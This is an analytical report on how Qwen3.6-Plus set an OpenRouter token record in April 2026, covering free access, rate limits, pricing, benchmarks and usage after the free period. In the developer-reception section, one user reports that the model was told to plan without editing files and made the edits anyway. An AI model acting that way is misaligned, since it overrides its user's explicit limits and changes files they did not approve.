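The weekly figures in the table come from a copy of OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* (2026) stored on April 2. The other two columns come from the general OpenRouter rankings page of about April 3 and the OpenRouter page of about April 8. Those pages don't label the period their figures cover, but it is almost certainly one day, since OpenClaw's weekly total averages 833 billion tokens a day (5.83 trillion ÷ 7). Neither page is likely to cover the record day.

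| Application | Week to about April 1 | One day, about April 2 | One day, about April 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 5.83 trillion | 822 billion | 613 billion |
| Kilo Code | 1.93 trillion | 302 billion | 186 billion |
| Claude Code | 734 billion | 166 billion | 223 billion |
| Cline | 591 billion | 97.2 billion | 52.2 billion |
| Hermes Agent | 189 billion | 64 billion | 157 billion |

All five are agents. Together with Roo Code, another coding agent, they sent 93% of the tokens from the ten largest applications around April 2 (1,472 billion of 1,576 billion). The rest of the top ten included Descript, a video and podcast editor, with 41.4 billion tokens, and Janitor AI, where people chat with fictional characters, with 26 billion.

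OpenClaw alone sent about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens (5.83 ÷ 22.7 trillion, using the total for the week of March 23). Alibaba described it as a coding agent, but it also manages files, browses the web and connects to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, running on the user's own computer. It can work around the clock, for instance preparing a daily briefing, so it may use tokens while its owner is asleep.

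Alibaba clearly wanted this traffic. It announced that the new model worked with OpenClaw, Claude Code, Kilo Code, Cline, OpenCode and its own Qwen Code, and gave setup instructions for some of them. Users could switch Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its own models, to Qwen by changing only a few settings.

But a good part of the record probably came from smaller applications, or from programs that didn't identify themselves. The ten largest applications sent about 1.58 trillion tokens to all models around April 2. At that level of activity, they would have had to send 89% of their traffic to Qwen (1.4 ÷ 1.58) to produce the record by themselves. Some of them may have been busier on April 3, but they also had many other models to choose from.

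CodeSOTA's *Which models do AI agents actually use?*, a compilation of OpenRouter's data from mid-April, is consistent with this. It lists 2.98 trillion tokens for Qwen3.6-Plus across 30 applications over 30 days. The free variant alone processed 6.27 trillion in the week to about April 7, so if CodeSOTA's figure includes free use, those applications sent less than half of the model's traffic. If the figure covers only the paid version, it has no bearing on the record.

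CodeSOTA also calls Qwen3.6-Plus the most widely adopted model, used in 27 of the 30 applications. That count can't be right, because only 21 applications on the same page use any Qwen model. CodeSOTA may have counted an application twice if it used both the free and the paid listing.

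## Free access to a capable model

The record was probably so large mainly because Qwen3.6-Plus was free. Its quality explains why developers picked it over the many other free models on OpenRouter. Alibaba offered both at once, so the figures from that week can't fully separate the effects of price and quality. Alibaba also had enough servers to process the traffic, which was necessary for the model to set a record.

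### The terms of the offer

On April 2, OpenRouter listed the free variant at $0 for both input and output tokens, with the full context window of one million tokens. In exchange, Alibaba received developers' data. By about April 6, OpenRouter had added a notice that the model collects prompts and answers, which may be used to improve it.

The April 2 copy of the listing has no such notice, so some developers may not have seen it on April 3, the day of the record. Those who switched from the preview had probably seen it on the preview's page, where OpenRouter showed it by about April 1. It is unclear whether Alibaba collected data from the finished model's first hours.

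OpenRouter itself promised not to train on customers' data. According to its *Pricing*, as it stood on April 2, customers could also turn off data retention by providers, for one request or their whole account. Alibaba had not released the weights of Qwen3.6-Plus, so only Alibaba could host it. A developer who turned off retention therefore presumably lost access to the free variant.

### How many accounts the record needed

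OpenRouter limited the use of free models by number of requests. In April 2026, an account could send them 50 requests a day, or 1,000 if its owner had bought at least $10 of credits, with a maximum of 20 a minute in both cases. According to an OpenRouter help page, the higher limit remains even if the balance later drops below $10. Failed attempts count towards the limit, which according to OpenRouter's *Free Variant* covers all free models together.

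An account on the lower limit could therefore run one 40-call job a day, and an account on the higher limit could run 25. The cap of 20 requests a minute hardly limited daily use, because an account could use up 1,000 requests in 50 minutes.

These limits imply a minimum number of accounts behind the record. Calls in the 40-call example average 59,500 tokens (2.38 million ÷ 40). At that average, 1.4 trillion tokens would be about 23.5 million calls, which would take at least 23,500 accounts making 1,000 calls each, or 471,000 making 50 each.

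The result depends on the number of tokens per request, which varies widely between users. In a Hacker News thread started by the user pretext, usagisushi reported making about 8,000 requests in two weeks on one of Alibaba's coding subscriptions, averaging around 80,000 tokens each. Another user, kristopolous, reported using about 300 million tokens a day with 1,000 free requests in Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code, or 300,000 per request. The average OpenRouter request in late 2025 was much smaller, at about 6,400 tokens, based on figures from Aubakirova and colleagues (6,000 + 400).

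| Tokens per call | Calls needed | Accounts at 1,000 calls a day | Accounts at 50 calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 (OpenRouter average, late 2025) | 219 million | 219,000 | 4.4 million |
| 59,500 (40-call example) | 23.5 million | 23,500 | 471,000 |
| 80,000 (usagisushi) | 17.5 million | 17,500 | 350,000 |
| 300,000 (kristopolous) | 4.7 million | 4,700 | 93,000 |
| 1 million (full context window) | 1.4 million | 1,400 | 28,000 |

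In theory, 1,400 accounts could have set the record if each had filled the context window 1,000 times. The real number was surely much higher, because few accounts reach their limit in a day. If the average account made 100 calls of 59,500 tokens, the record took about 235,000 accounts.

Most of the tokens probably came from accounts on the higher limit. At the example's rate, an account could use at most 3 million tokens a day on the lower limit (50 × 59,500) and 60 million on the higher one. Anyone running an agent for hours had good reason to buy $10 of credits, especially as they could still spend them on other models.

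OpenRouter may not have applied the limits to everyone, though. In documentation from December 2026, OpenRouter mentions accounts and endpoints that are exempt from the free-model limits, without naming any. If it made such exceptions in April, a few large customers could have sent much of the traffic, and there could have been fewer than 1,400 accounts.

The number of accounts isn't the number of people either. A developer can build an app on one account and serve thousands of users through it. Someone could also open several accounts, although OpenRouter warns in *Limits*, as of June 2026, that this won't raise their limit because the company governs capacity "globally". OpenRouter doesn't explain how it enforces that.

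### What changes when tokens are free

Alibaba later charged $0.325 per million input tokens and $1.95 per million output tokens on OpenRouter. At those prices, the 40-call job would cost about 81 cents before caching (2.36 × $0.325 + 0.02 × $1.95). One such job a day would be a minor expense, but 25 would cost about $20. For kristopolous, 300 million tokens a day would cost about $98 in input alone (300 × $0.325). He or she wrote that "$0 is hard to beat" and estimated that Anthropic would charge $1,500 a day for that much use.

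Paying customers can save money by keeping their token counts down. They can start a new session when the history gets long, stop an agent that is repeating itself, or give simple steps to a cheaper model. One Hacker News commenter, alexsmirnov, sends web searches and codebase research to the cheapest model that passes an evaluation. None of this saves money on a free model. OpenRouter's limit of 1,000 requests even encourages long prompts, because a developer can get more done by putting more text into each request.

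Some work that nobody would pay for also becomes worthwhile when tokens are free. An agent can try five solutions to the same bug, or check a mailbox every few minutes all night. Another commenter, Someone1234, pointed out that cheaper calls make it realistic to run whole datasets through a model automatically.

Users still had to wait for answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, later measured a wait of 36.3 seconds for the first token from Alibaba's API, compared with a median of 12 seconds for models at similar prices. An agent that waited that long at every step would need about ten hours to use up 1,000 requests.

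Developers already on OpenRouter could switch to the model by changing only the model name in their requests. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes switching between models on OpenRouter as relatively frictionless, whereas people who leave a chat service can't easily take their conversation history with them.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a study of how quickly models lose value, describes them as application developers who want the option to switch and often use several models. Its data do not include large companies with negotiated contracts. A free launch should therefore attract more traffic on OpenRouter than the same offer would elsewhere.

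Some evidence suggests that price matters little even on OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues compared models on the platform and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. If that relationship held for large price differences, a model at a tenth of the price would get 12% to 16% more use (0.9^−e = 1.005 to 1.007 gives e = 0.047 to 0.066, and 10^e = 1.12 to 1.16).

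However, that estimate is a poor guide to a free launch. It compares different models, and the expensive ones are usually better, which hides some of the effect of price. The formula also can't be used at a price of zero, where it predicts infinite use.

Customers may also have become more sensitive to price since then. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million, compared with $0.23 for open ones. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American laboratories had only 23%. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, since the second leaves out closed models from other companies, including Qwen3.6-Plus. Cheaper models had also improved, which may explain part of the drop.

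### The value of the free tokens

At the later list price, the record day's tokens would have cost roughly $490,000. This assumes the same split as on April 6, when 98.3% of tokens were input and the rest, including reasoning, were output. On that split, the day's total was about 1,376 billion input tokens, which would have cost $447,000, and 24 billion output tokens, which would have cost $46,000. At the same average price per token, the free variant's 4.6 trillion tokens for the whole week would have cost about $1.6 million.

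OpenRouter was charging that list price by April 28, but it already included a discount. In June, OpenRouter marked it as "35% off". According to Artificial Analysis, Alibaba's own price was $0.50 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens. At that price, the day's tokens would have cost $760,000.

Caching lowers the estimate. A later version of OpenRouter's paid listing gave the average input price customers paid as $0.175 per million tokens. An unlabelled figure of 51.7% beside it is almost certainly the share of input that was cached, because it gives nearly the same price (0.483 × $0.325 + 0.517 × $0.0325 = $0.174). At $0.175, the record day comes to about $290,000. If 94% of the input had been cached, as is typical of coding agents, the average input price would have been about $0.055 per million tokens and the day's total about $120,000.

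| Price basis | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Value of the record day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own price | $0.50 | $3.00 | $760,000 |
| Later list price on OpenRouter | $0.325 | $1.95 | $490,000 |
| Later effective price | $0.175 | $1.95 | $290,000 |
| List price with 94% of input cached | $0.055 | $1.95 | $120,000 |

Alibaba's lost sales were smaller than these amounts, because many users would have used the model less, or not at all, if it had not been free. In June, when the model was two months old, the paid listing processed 383 billion tokens in a week, a daily average of about 4% of the one-day record (383 ÷ 7 ÷ 1,400). OpenRouter also gave up some income, since its 5.5% fee on credits would have brought in about $27,000 on $490,000 of use.

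The estimates also don't show what the day cost Alibaba. A price can be above or below the cost of serving a request, which depends on the hardware, the electricity and how busy the servers are. Using capacity that would otherwise be idle adds little cost. Alibaba hasn't disclosed the model's size, which makes the cost harder for outsiders to estimate.

The design of Qwen3.6-Plus probably kept the cost of long prompts down. The model uses linear attention, so the computation needed to relate the parts of a text to each other grows in proportion to the text's length, rather than with the square of the length as in standard attention. It also has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token. Alibaba's actual cost could still be higher or lower than any of the values in the table.

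### What Alibaba gained

The prompts and answers could be very useful for training. A record of an agent's work often shows whether each step succeeded, because after the model proposes an edit, the next prompt contains the test result. Ordinary chats rarely include such a clear result. However, the amount of new text was much smaller than the total token count. It was about 58 billion tokens if all the traffic was like the 40-call example.

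On Hacker News, the user usagisushi suspected that Alibaba was subsidizing its coding subscription "just to gather data on agentic workflows". The notice on OpenRouter would permit Alibaba to gather similar data through the free variant, but it doesn't prove that Alibaba trained on the data.

The data collection also put some developers off. In the Hacker News thread, daft_pink could not imagine sending clients' private data to Alibaba. Another commenter, the_pwner224, was more worried about American companies and was considering Alibaba for privacy. Work on confidential code was probably underrepresented in the free traffic, although there is no way to measure by how much.

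Alibaba also got publicity. OpenRouter itself announced the record, and China News Service called Qwen3.6-Plus the model most in demand among companies and developers. Chinese AI companies may need this exposure more than American ones. A Hacker News commenter called try-working argued that the smaller Chinese labs are bad at marketing and depend on services such as OpenRouter to reach customers.

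The free variant also made the model easy to try. One commenter, simonw, opened an account and connected PayPal to test it through Alibaba's own API, then noticed that OpenRouter was offering it for free. According to Alibaba's announcement, every user who signed in to Qwen Code also got 1,000 free calls a day. Those calls went to Alibaba through its own sign-in, so they should not be in OpenRouter's count.

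Alibaba continued to compete on price after the launch. In June, *Alibaba slashes Qwen AI model price during US working hours* (Shen, 2026) reported that the company had cut the price of Qwen models on the coding platform Qoder to attract American users during their working day.

### Benchmarks and independent tests

Alibaba reported that Qwen3.6-Plus scored 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. Alibaba ran the test with its own agent and claimed that the model closely matched the industry's leaders on code repair. Constellation Research's *Alibaba's Qwen launches new flagship LLM with Qwen 3.6-Plus* (2026) put the model's coding results in the range of Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.5.

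Users of Arena also rated it highly for code. By April 20, the finished model was seventh on Arena's coding leaderboard with 1,476 points, and Alibaba was third among developers. It was only 36th on the general text leaderboard, so its strength was in programming. Programming was also the main use of the agents that sent most of the identified traffic on OpenRouter.

Independent testers got somewhat lower results. The later OpenRouter listing includes a SWE-bench score of 73.4% from the model evaluation company Vals AI, 5.4 percentage points below Alibaba's. The agent and its settings affect the score, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Alibaba exaggerated. On another coding test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, Artificial Analysis measured 61.4% and Vals AI 53.2%.

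By April 8, Artificial Analysis had scored the model 50 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, according to the news site Dataconomy. The median for reasoning models at similar prices was 13. The model was also wordy, producing 100 million output tokens during those tests, compared with a median of 23 million.

Qwen3.6-Plus did much worse on some harder programming tests. Vals AI recorded 25.6% on Vibe Code Bench, 11.1% on a code migration test and zero on ProgramBench. It was not the best coding model available, but it was very good for its price, and it was free for a few weeks.

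### Developers' reception

Many developers on Hacker News shared Aurornis's objection to the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5, since version 4.6 had been out for about two months. Alibaba had also used Google's Gemini 3 Pro instead of version 3.1. Another commenter, eis, noticed that the coding comparisons left out OpenAI's models. Some thought Alibaba was being deliberately deceptive. srmatto pointed out that Qwen was behind even the older Opus on many of the tests.

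Others thought the comparison was useful because they remembered how good Opus 4.5 was and wanted to know whether a cheaper model had caught up. One of them, bensyverson, wrote that getting something close to Opus 4.5 for free would be "noteworthy", even if it wasn't suitable for the most critical work.

People who had tried the model disagreed about it:

- On a private test of 25 agent tasks, nl gave the free version 23, a score that only four models had beaten. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.5 27B, had also scored 23.
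- girvo found it notably worse than Qwen3.5-Plus in the same coding agent, and saw it get stuck in loops of reasoning.
- wg0 reported more invented content than with MiniMax M2.5, along with duplicated code and loops.
- noelsusman told it to plan without editing any files, and it consistently went ahead with the edits.

These are a few people's first impressions, so they are weak evidence of how common the problems were. Loops are still relevant to the token record because every repeated step adds to the count. On a paid model, the developer has a reason to stop a loop because it adds to the bill.

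### Price or quality

China News Service credited the rise in use to the model's strong performance, but neither performance nor free access can be the whole explanation. The same developers could have used better models on OpenRouter if they had been willing to pay. OpenRouter also had more than 25 free models on April 2, and none of the others is known to have processed a trillion tokens in a day.

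Some free models may have lacked the capacity to handle as much traffic as Qwen3.6-Plus did. On the record day, Alibaba processed an average of 16 million tokens a second (1.4 trillion ÷ 86,400), or about 270 calls a second at the size in the 40-call example. According to OpenRouter's documentation, providers contribute the capacity for free models and may limit requests at busy times. A good free model limited in this way could not reach that volume, however many developers wanted to use it.

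The preview offers a partial test, because it had the same price and context window as the finished model. Around April 1, OpenRouter's page showed 608 billion tokens for the preview in one day, so the record was 2.3 times as high (1.4 ÷ 0.608). The price can't explain that increase, and the improvement in quality seems too small to. Arena scored the finished model 16 points higher than the preview, which on a standard Elo scale means users would prefer it in about 52% of direct comparisons (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−16/400))).

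Publicity probably did more, since only the finished model had a formal launch. Preview users also switched to the finished model. If all of the preview's daily traffic of 608 billion tokens moved with them, it made up 43% of the 1.4 trillion record. Some users may have had to switch, because within hours of the launch a Hacker News commenter complained that the model, probably meaning the preview, had already disappeared from OpenRouter.

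The end of free access is a more direct test, since the price changed while the model stayed the same. The comparison is still imperfect, because other companies kept releasing models and some people would have lost interest in a new model anyway. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which OpenRouter charged a randomly chosen half of its accounts the later list price and gave the other half free access. The difference in use between the two groups would show the effect of price, and the amount of paid use would show how much people valued the model.

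Without an experiment, OpenRouter could learn a lot from its own records about whether quality or price was the main attraction. If it was quality, many of the accounts that used the free variant would have paid for Qwen3.6-Plus afterwards, and many would have come from expensive models. If it was price, most would have come from other cheap or free models and then moved to the next free one, even if that model was worse.

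## Usage after the free period, and comparable launches

By the week of April 13 to 19, Qwen3.6-Plus was no longer among OpenRouter's nine most-used models. In June, as a paid model, it processed about 4% as many tokens per day as it had on April 3. The end of free access probably explains most of that drop. But developers may have started using it less while it was still free, and at least one other model launched for free in 2026 kept much of its traffic after it stopped being free.

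### When free access ended

The free variant probably closed between April 8 and April 19. On April 2, OpenRouter also had a listing without ":free" in its name but showed no price for it, so at first developers could use the model on the platform only through the free variant. The free variant was still open around April 6. AI Viewer, an independent catalogue of OpenRouter models, last updated its entry for the free variant on April 8, with a price of zero. This is only weak evidence that the variant was still open that day, since a catalogue can keep an entry after a listing closes.

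Alibaba was also ending the other free way to use the model. ai-suka's *Qwen Code Free Tier Discontinued* (2026), a post on a small blog, reports that Alibaba cut the free allowance in its coding agent from 1,000 calls a day to 100 on April 13 and ended it on April 15. The free tier had lasted eight months.

The weekly rankings also suggest that use of the model fell soon after April 5. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the Chinese models in the top nine processed 4.441 trillion tokens from April 13 to 19, down 23.77% from the week before. The total for April 6 to 12 was therefore about 5.8 trillion (4.441 ÷ 0.7623). At the pace of the record day, the free variant alone would have processed 9.8 trillion that week (1.4 × 7). So either free access ended during the week or developers were already using the model much less.

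### Usage before and after

Some evidence suggests that usage fell before the price changed. OpenRouter's leaderboard of about April 8 showed the free variant processing 6.27 trillion tokens over seven days. The variant had processed 4.6 trillion of them by April 5, which leaves 1.67 trillion. If the seven days ended on Tuesday, April 7, it averaged 0.84 trillion a day on Monday and Tuesday, 40% below the record. If they ended on Monday, it processed all 1.67 trillion that day, which would have been a new record, but nobody reported one.

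The lower figure is more likely. It also fits the 806 billion tokens on OpenRouter's page around April 6, which would then be close to a full day's count. The model could still lead the daily ranking at that level. On April 8, Zhitong's *Understanding the Market* (2026), a note on Alibaba's share price, reported that the model had led the ranking for four days in a row. Monday was a public holiday in much of Europe, which may have reduced usage, and some developers had probably finished trying the model out.

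| Period | Tokens per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 3 | more than 1.4 trillion | OpenRouter's figure; the date is an inference |
| April 6 and 7 | about 0.84 trillion | calculation from two weekly totals |
| April 13 to 19 | less than 0.14 trillion | calculation from the model's absence from the top nine |
| One week in June | 0.055 trillion | weekly total for the paid listing |

The limit for mid-April, about 0.137 trillion tokens a day, is the daily average for MiniMax M2.7, which placed seventh that week with 0.961 trillion tokens. Any listing outside the top nine had fewer.

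A copy of OpenRouter's page for the paid listing from April 28 almost certainly covers only part of that day. It shows 1.99 billion prompt tokens and 18.5 million completion tokens, or 0.14% of the record. At June's rate of 55 billion tokens a day, the listing would process that many in under an hour (2.01 ÷ 54.7 × 24 = 0.88 hours), so someone may have saved the page soon after midnight UTC. On May 12 OpenRouter ranked the listing 31st for the week, which is low but does not suggest that users had abandoned it.

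In a partial day of data, the paid listing received about 23 prompt tokens for every output token, counting reasoning as output (1.99 billion ÷ 88.4 million). The free variant had received 57 on April 6. Paying customers may have run fewer long agent sessions or kept their prompts shorter to save money. With so little traffic, a few large customers could also have shifted the ratio.

June's daily volume was still 93% below that of April 6 and 7 (1 − 54.7 ÷ 835). The platform had grown a great deal in the meantime. The free variant processed 17% of all tokens in the record week (4.6 ÷ 27), and the paid listing processed about 0.8% in June (0.383 ÷ 46.7).

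Some of the missing users may have kept using the model outside OpenRouter. Alibaba's coding subscription costs $50 a month, according to ai-suka. Someone running 25 of the 40-call jobs a day on OpenRouter would spend about $20 a day before caching, and would pass $50 in less than three days. Heavy users therefore had good reason to buy from Alibaba directly, and OpenRouter's token counts would not include their usage.

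Qwen3.6-Plus had left the top nine the week before a group of newer models came out, so they can't explain the first part of its fall. According to iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026), a Chinese market research report, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Tencent's Hy3 preview, DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's own Qwen3.6-Max were all released between April 20 and 26. These models probably made it harder for the paid listing to recover. In November OpenRouter still sold Qwen3.6-Plus at its April price, alongside 39 other Qwen text models.

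### The platform's decline in April

OpenRouter's total fell to 20.6 trillion tokens in the week of April 13 to 19, according to Coinlive. It was the second weekly fall in a row, after ten weeks of growth. The total was 6.4 trillion below the record week's 27 trillion, a drop close to the 6.24 trillion tokens the two free Qwen listings had processed in that week. All other models together processed 20.8 trillion tokens in the record week and at most 20.6 trillion in mid-April.

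The total was back where it had been a month earlier. BestHub's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* (2026) gives 20.4 trillion tokens for March 16 to 22.

Some developers moved to other models. Usage of Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had fallen to about 0.6 trillion tokens in the week of April 6 to 12 (1.15 ÷ 1.90), then rose by 90%, to 1.15 trillion. Usage of the American models in the top nine rose by 21%, to 4.9 trillion, and overtook that of the Chinese ones for the first time in nearly two months. Together these gains come to about 1.4 trillion tokens, far less than the free Qwen traffic. Models outside the top nine may have gained too, but OpenRouter's total fell, which suggests that much of the free work stopped or left the platform.

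Rising prices are another possible cause. On April 20, National Business Daily ran a headline about who was paying for the rise in AI computing prices. iResearch reports that nearly all API prices in China rose at the start of April, when Chinese companies had limited access to advanced chips. These conditions could explain why the leading Chinese models lost traffic while the American ones gained, and why Alibaba stopped offering Qwen3.6-Plus for free, since free users take up computing capacity that a company could sell. The weekly totals are too coarse to separate these effects, but the loss of the Qwen traffic is large enough to account for the whole decline.

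The decline lasted only two weeks. Song Xinyue's (宋欣悦) weekly report for National Business Daily, *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑* (宋, 2026), records nine straight weeks of growth up to June 21, so growth resumed in the week of April 20 to 26, when the new Chinese models came out. By mid-June the platform was processing 46.7 trillion tokens a week.

### Comparable launches

Several other companies offered models for free on OpenRouter in 2026, often under a code name before the official release. The table compares these models with Qwen3.6-Plus and with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which developers paid for from the start.

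| Model | Price and dates | Weekly tokens | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3.5 Flash (free), from StepFun | free; start date unclear | 1.34 trillion, March 9 to 15 | outside the top nine by mid-April |
| Hunter Alpha, from Xiaomi | presumably free; from March 11 | 0.67 trillion in five days | became MiMo V2 Pro: 4.65 trillion around April 1, 1.15 trillion in mid-April |
| Qwen3.6 Plus (free) | free from April 2 | 4.6 trillion in under four days | 0.38 trillion in a week in June, paid |
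| Ox Alpha, from Z.ai | free from August 20 | 15.7 trillion, August 24 to 30 | became GLM-5.3-Flash: 12.4 trillion the next week, paid |
| MiniMax M3 | free from August 24 to September 6 | 5.02 trillion, August 31 to September 6 | outside the top nine the next week |
| Space Bunny Alpha, developer unknown | free from September 23 | 13.9 trillion in five days | outside the top five by October 5 to 11 |
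| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | paid from September 10 | 4.94 trillion in its first days | 41 trillion, October 5 to 11 |

The two March launches were much smaller, and so was OpenRouter at the time. *中国AI大模型调用量连续两周超越美国！神秘模型Hunter Alpha上榜* (宋, 2026) describes Hunter Alpha as an agent model with a one-million-token context window, the same size as Qwen3.6-Plus's. Digital Applied identifies Hunter Alpha as an early version of MiMo V2 Pro.

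MiniMax M3 comes closest to a test of free access alone. It had been out for almost three months when the Chinese company MiniMax made it free for exactly two weeks, so curiosity about a new model played little part. *中国AI大模型调用量连续十九周领跑* (宋, 2026) reports a 95% rise to 5.02 trillion tokens in the week to September 6. The week before, with about 2.6 trillion tokens (5.02 ÷ 1.95), was also free, so the rise does not compare free use with paid use. *中国AI大模型调用量连续二十周领跑* (宋, 2026) reports that M3 left the top nine the next week. The sixth-placed model had 4.94 trillion tokens that week, so M3 had fewer, but its loss could have been modest or very large.

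Being new may have helped M3 nearly as much as being free. From June 15 to 21, soon after its release, it had processed 3.77 trillion of the platform's 46.7 trillion tokens, or 8%. In its better free week, it processed 5.02 trillion of 115 trillion, or 4.4%.

Ox Alpha is the strongest evidence that a free launch can lead to lasting use. On August 26 Z.ai revealed that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash, released its weights and began charging for it (宋, 2026, *中国AI大模型调用量连续十八周领跑*). The paid version processed 6.16 trillion tokens by August 30 and 12.4 trillion in the following week. The second figure was 57% of the 21.86 trillion that the free and paid versions had processed together the week before. In October the paid version was still processing 12.2 trillion a week.

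Z.ai had several advantages over Alibaba. It priced the model at a tenth of the price of its larger GLM-5.3, and at half that during an introductory discount. Because the weights were open, other companies could host the model and compete on price, whereas only Alibaba could host Qwen3.6-Plus. Ox Alpha may also have been a stronger model for its time. An independent researcher, Ben Davis, gave it ten tasks from the coding test DeepSWE, and it passed about 80%, against 65% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Ten tasks are too few to rank models reliably, but nobody reported Qwen3.6-Plus beating the leading models by that much.

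Tencent's Hy3 may be a similar case. Willison noted on July 6, in *tencent/Hy3* (2026), that the model was free on OpenRouter until July 21. A Tencent model was in the weekly top five in mid-July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). At the start of August, after the offer should have ended, Hy3 ranked third, up more than 999% in a week, according to the 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily) news flash *中国产品包揽全球大模型调用量前五 国产大模型调用量全球领先* (2026). Users moving from the free listing to the paid one would produce this kind of jump. If that happened, many of them stayed when they had to pay.

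Developers sent Space Bunny Alpha an average of 2.8 trillion tokens a day (13.9 trillion ÷ 5 days) without knowing which company had made it or was receiving their text. *周Token消耗榜丨146万亿创新高，“太空兔”领衔4款新模型入榜* (未来科技界, 2026) describes an attempt to identify the model by its tokenizer, in which its token counts matched those of MiniMax's models on all 50 test strings.

Large swings also happen without a free offer. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 fell from 9.14 trillion tokens in the last week of August to about 2.4 trillion, then rose to 7.77 trillion, apparently without being free in any of those weeks. *中国AI大模型调用量连续6周领跑！全球前5中占4席，DeepSeek稳居第1；Claude跌出前5* (宋, 2026) reports that weekly use of MiMo-V2.5-Pro rose by 321% after a large price cut, but that the model soon dropped out of the top nine. Price is the likely cause of Qwen3.6-Plus's fall because the fall was large, lasted a long time and coincided closely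 with the end of free access, but given these other swings, the fall alone does not prove that users cared only about price.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash shows that developers will also pay for very large volumes if the price is low enough. Its usage grew from 19.6 trillion tokens in the week to September 27 to 41 trillion two weeks later. DeepSeek's off-peak prices are 1 yuan per million tokens of new input, 0.02 yuan for cached input and 4 yuan for output, which is close to free for agent traffic because most of that traffic is repeated text. With perfect caching, the 40-call job would cost about 0.22 yuan (0.098 × 1 + 2.262 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 4), or 3 cents at seven yuan to the dollar, and twice as much at peak times. The same job on the paid Qwen3.6-Plus would cost about 15 cents (0.098 × $0.406 + 2.262 × $0.0325 + 0.02 × $1.95).

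### Which models keep their early users

Use of a model on OpenRouter normally falls after launch. Aubakirova and colleagues followed cohorts, groups of users who started with a model in the same month, and found that most shrank quickly. The cohorts with the best retention included users who started with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025. About 40% of each group were still active in the fifth month. Later cohorts of the same models kept a smaller share of their users.

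They call this the "glass slipper" effect. In their account, some developers have a task that no existing model can do well or cheaply enough. When a new model can, these developers build their software around it and have little reason to switch, even when better models appear. People try models without such an advantage and move on. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had no cohort of users that stayed.

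In several cohorts of DeepSeek users, by contrast, the share who were active rose again after two or three months. Aubakirova and colleagues interpret this as people trying alternatives and coming back.

The retention curves are good evidence that early users leave quickly, but weaker evidence of why some stay. Without access to the text of requests, the study could not show whether loyal users had a task that only one model could do. It also counted people as retained if they came back, however little they used the model. Someone who replaced a thousand free requests a day with one paid request would still count, although the token total would fall sharply.

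If the explanation is right, Qwen3.6-Plus was poorly placed to keep its users. Its coding scores were close to those of a model Anthropic had already replaced, so its main novelty was offering that quality for free. Tasks that were practical only because the model was free would stop being practical when the price rose. The cohort study ended in November 2025, before Qwen3.6-Plus existed.

Free access can also change who uses a model. Elon Musk's xAI gave its model away through some consumer apps in late 2025. Programming had often made up more than 80% of xAI's tokens on OpenRouter, but that share fell as role-play and academic questions grew. Aubakirova and colleagues think the offer probably brought in many people who weren't developers. Those users may be quicker to leave than a company that has built a product on the model.

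### Later records

MiMo-V2.5 also passed 1.4 trillion tokens in a day, by the start of August at the latest. The Chinese news flash on Hy3 reports that MiMo-V2.5 processed 10.5 trillion tokens in the latest week, an average of 1.5 trillion a day, so it must have reached that level on at least one day. It had processed about 9.4 trillion the week before (10.5 ÷ 1.12), or 1.34 trillion a day, and its best day that week could easily have beaten Qwen's record too.

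The record probably stood until July. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the leading model in the last full week of June, processed 4.66 trillion tokens that week, according to *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%* (宋, 2026). To pass 1.4 trillion in one day, it would have needed to process 30% of the week's tokens that day (1.4 ÷ 4.66). Such an uneven week is unlikely for a model that had been first for six weeks, though a newly launched model might have one.

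New records soon followed. Ox Alpha's 36% rise to 15.7 trillion tokens implies that it processed about 11.5 trillion in its first four days (15.7 ÷ 1.36), or 2.9 trillion a day, about twice Qwen's record. By October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged about 5.9 trillion tokens a day on Chu's figures (41 trillion ÷ 7), about double Ox Alpha's rate.

The April record still stands out as a share of OpenRouter's traffic. Qwen3.6-Plus had about 32% of the platform's traffic on its record day, while V4.1 Flash processed 24% of all tokens in its 41-trillion week (41 trillion of 172 trillion). However, a model's best day is expected to be higher than a weekly average.

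## What OpenRouter token counts show about adoption

OpenRouter's token counts are good evidence of how much text developers send to each model on one platform and how quickly they switch models. They are weak evidence of how many people use a model, what they pay for it or whether they keep using it. The platform is also small. Qwen3.6-Plus's one-day record of 1.4 trillion tokens was about 1.3% of what Google alone processed on an average day that spring.

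### What adoption can mean

Token counts are a poor guide to the number of users because a few accounts send most of the tokens. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses account-level data licensed from OpenRouter, covering 380 trillion tokens from January 2024 to April 2026. When an account used a particular model on a given day, it used a median of 16,330 tokens and an average of 372,900. The 75th percentile was 109,200 and the 90th was 558,900. The busiest tenth of these cases must have accounted for at least two thirds of all tokens, because the other nine tenths can have contributed at most 119,300 tokens to the average (0.5 × 16,330 + 0.25 × 109,200 + 0.15 × 558,900).

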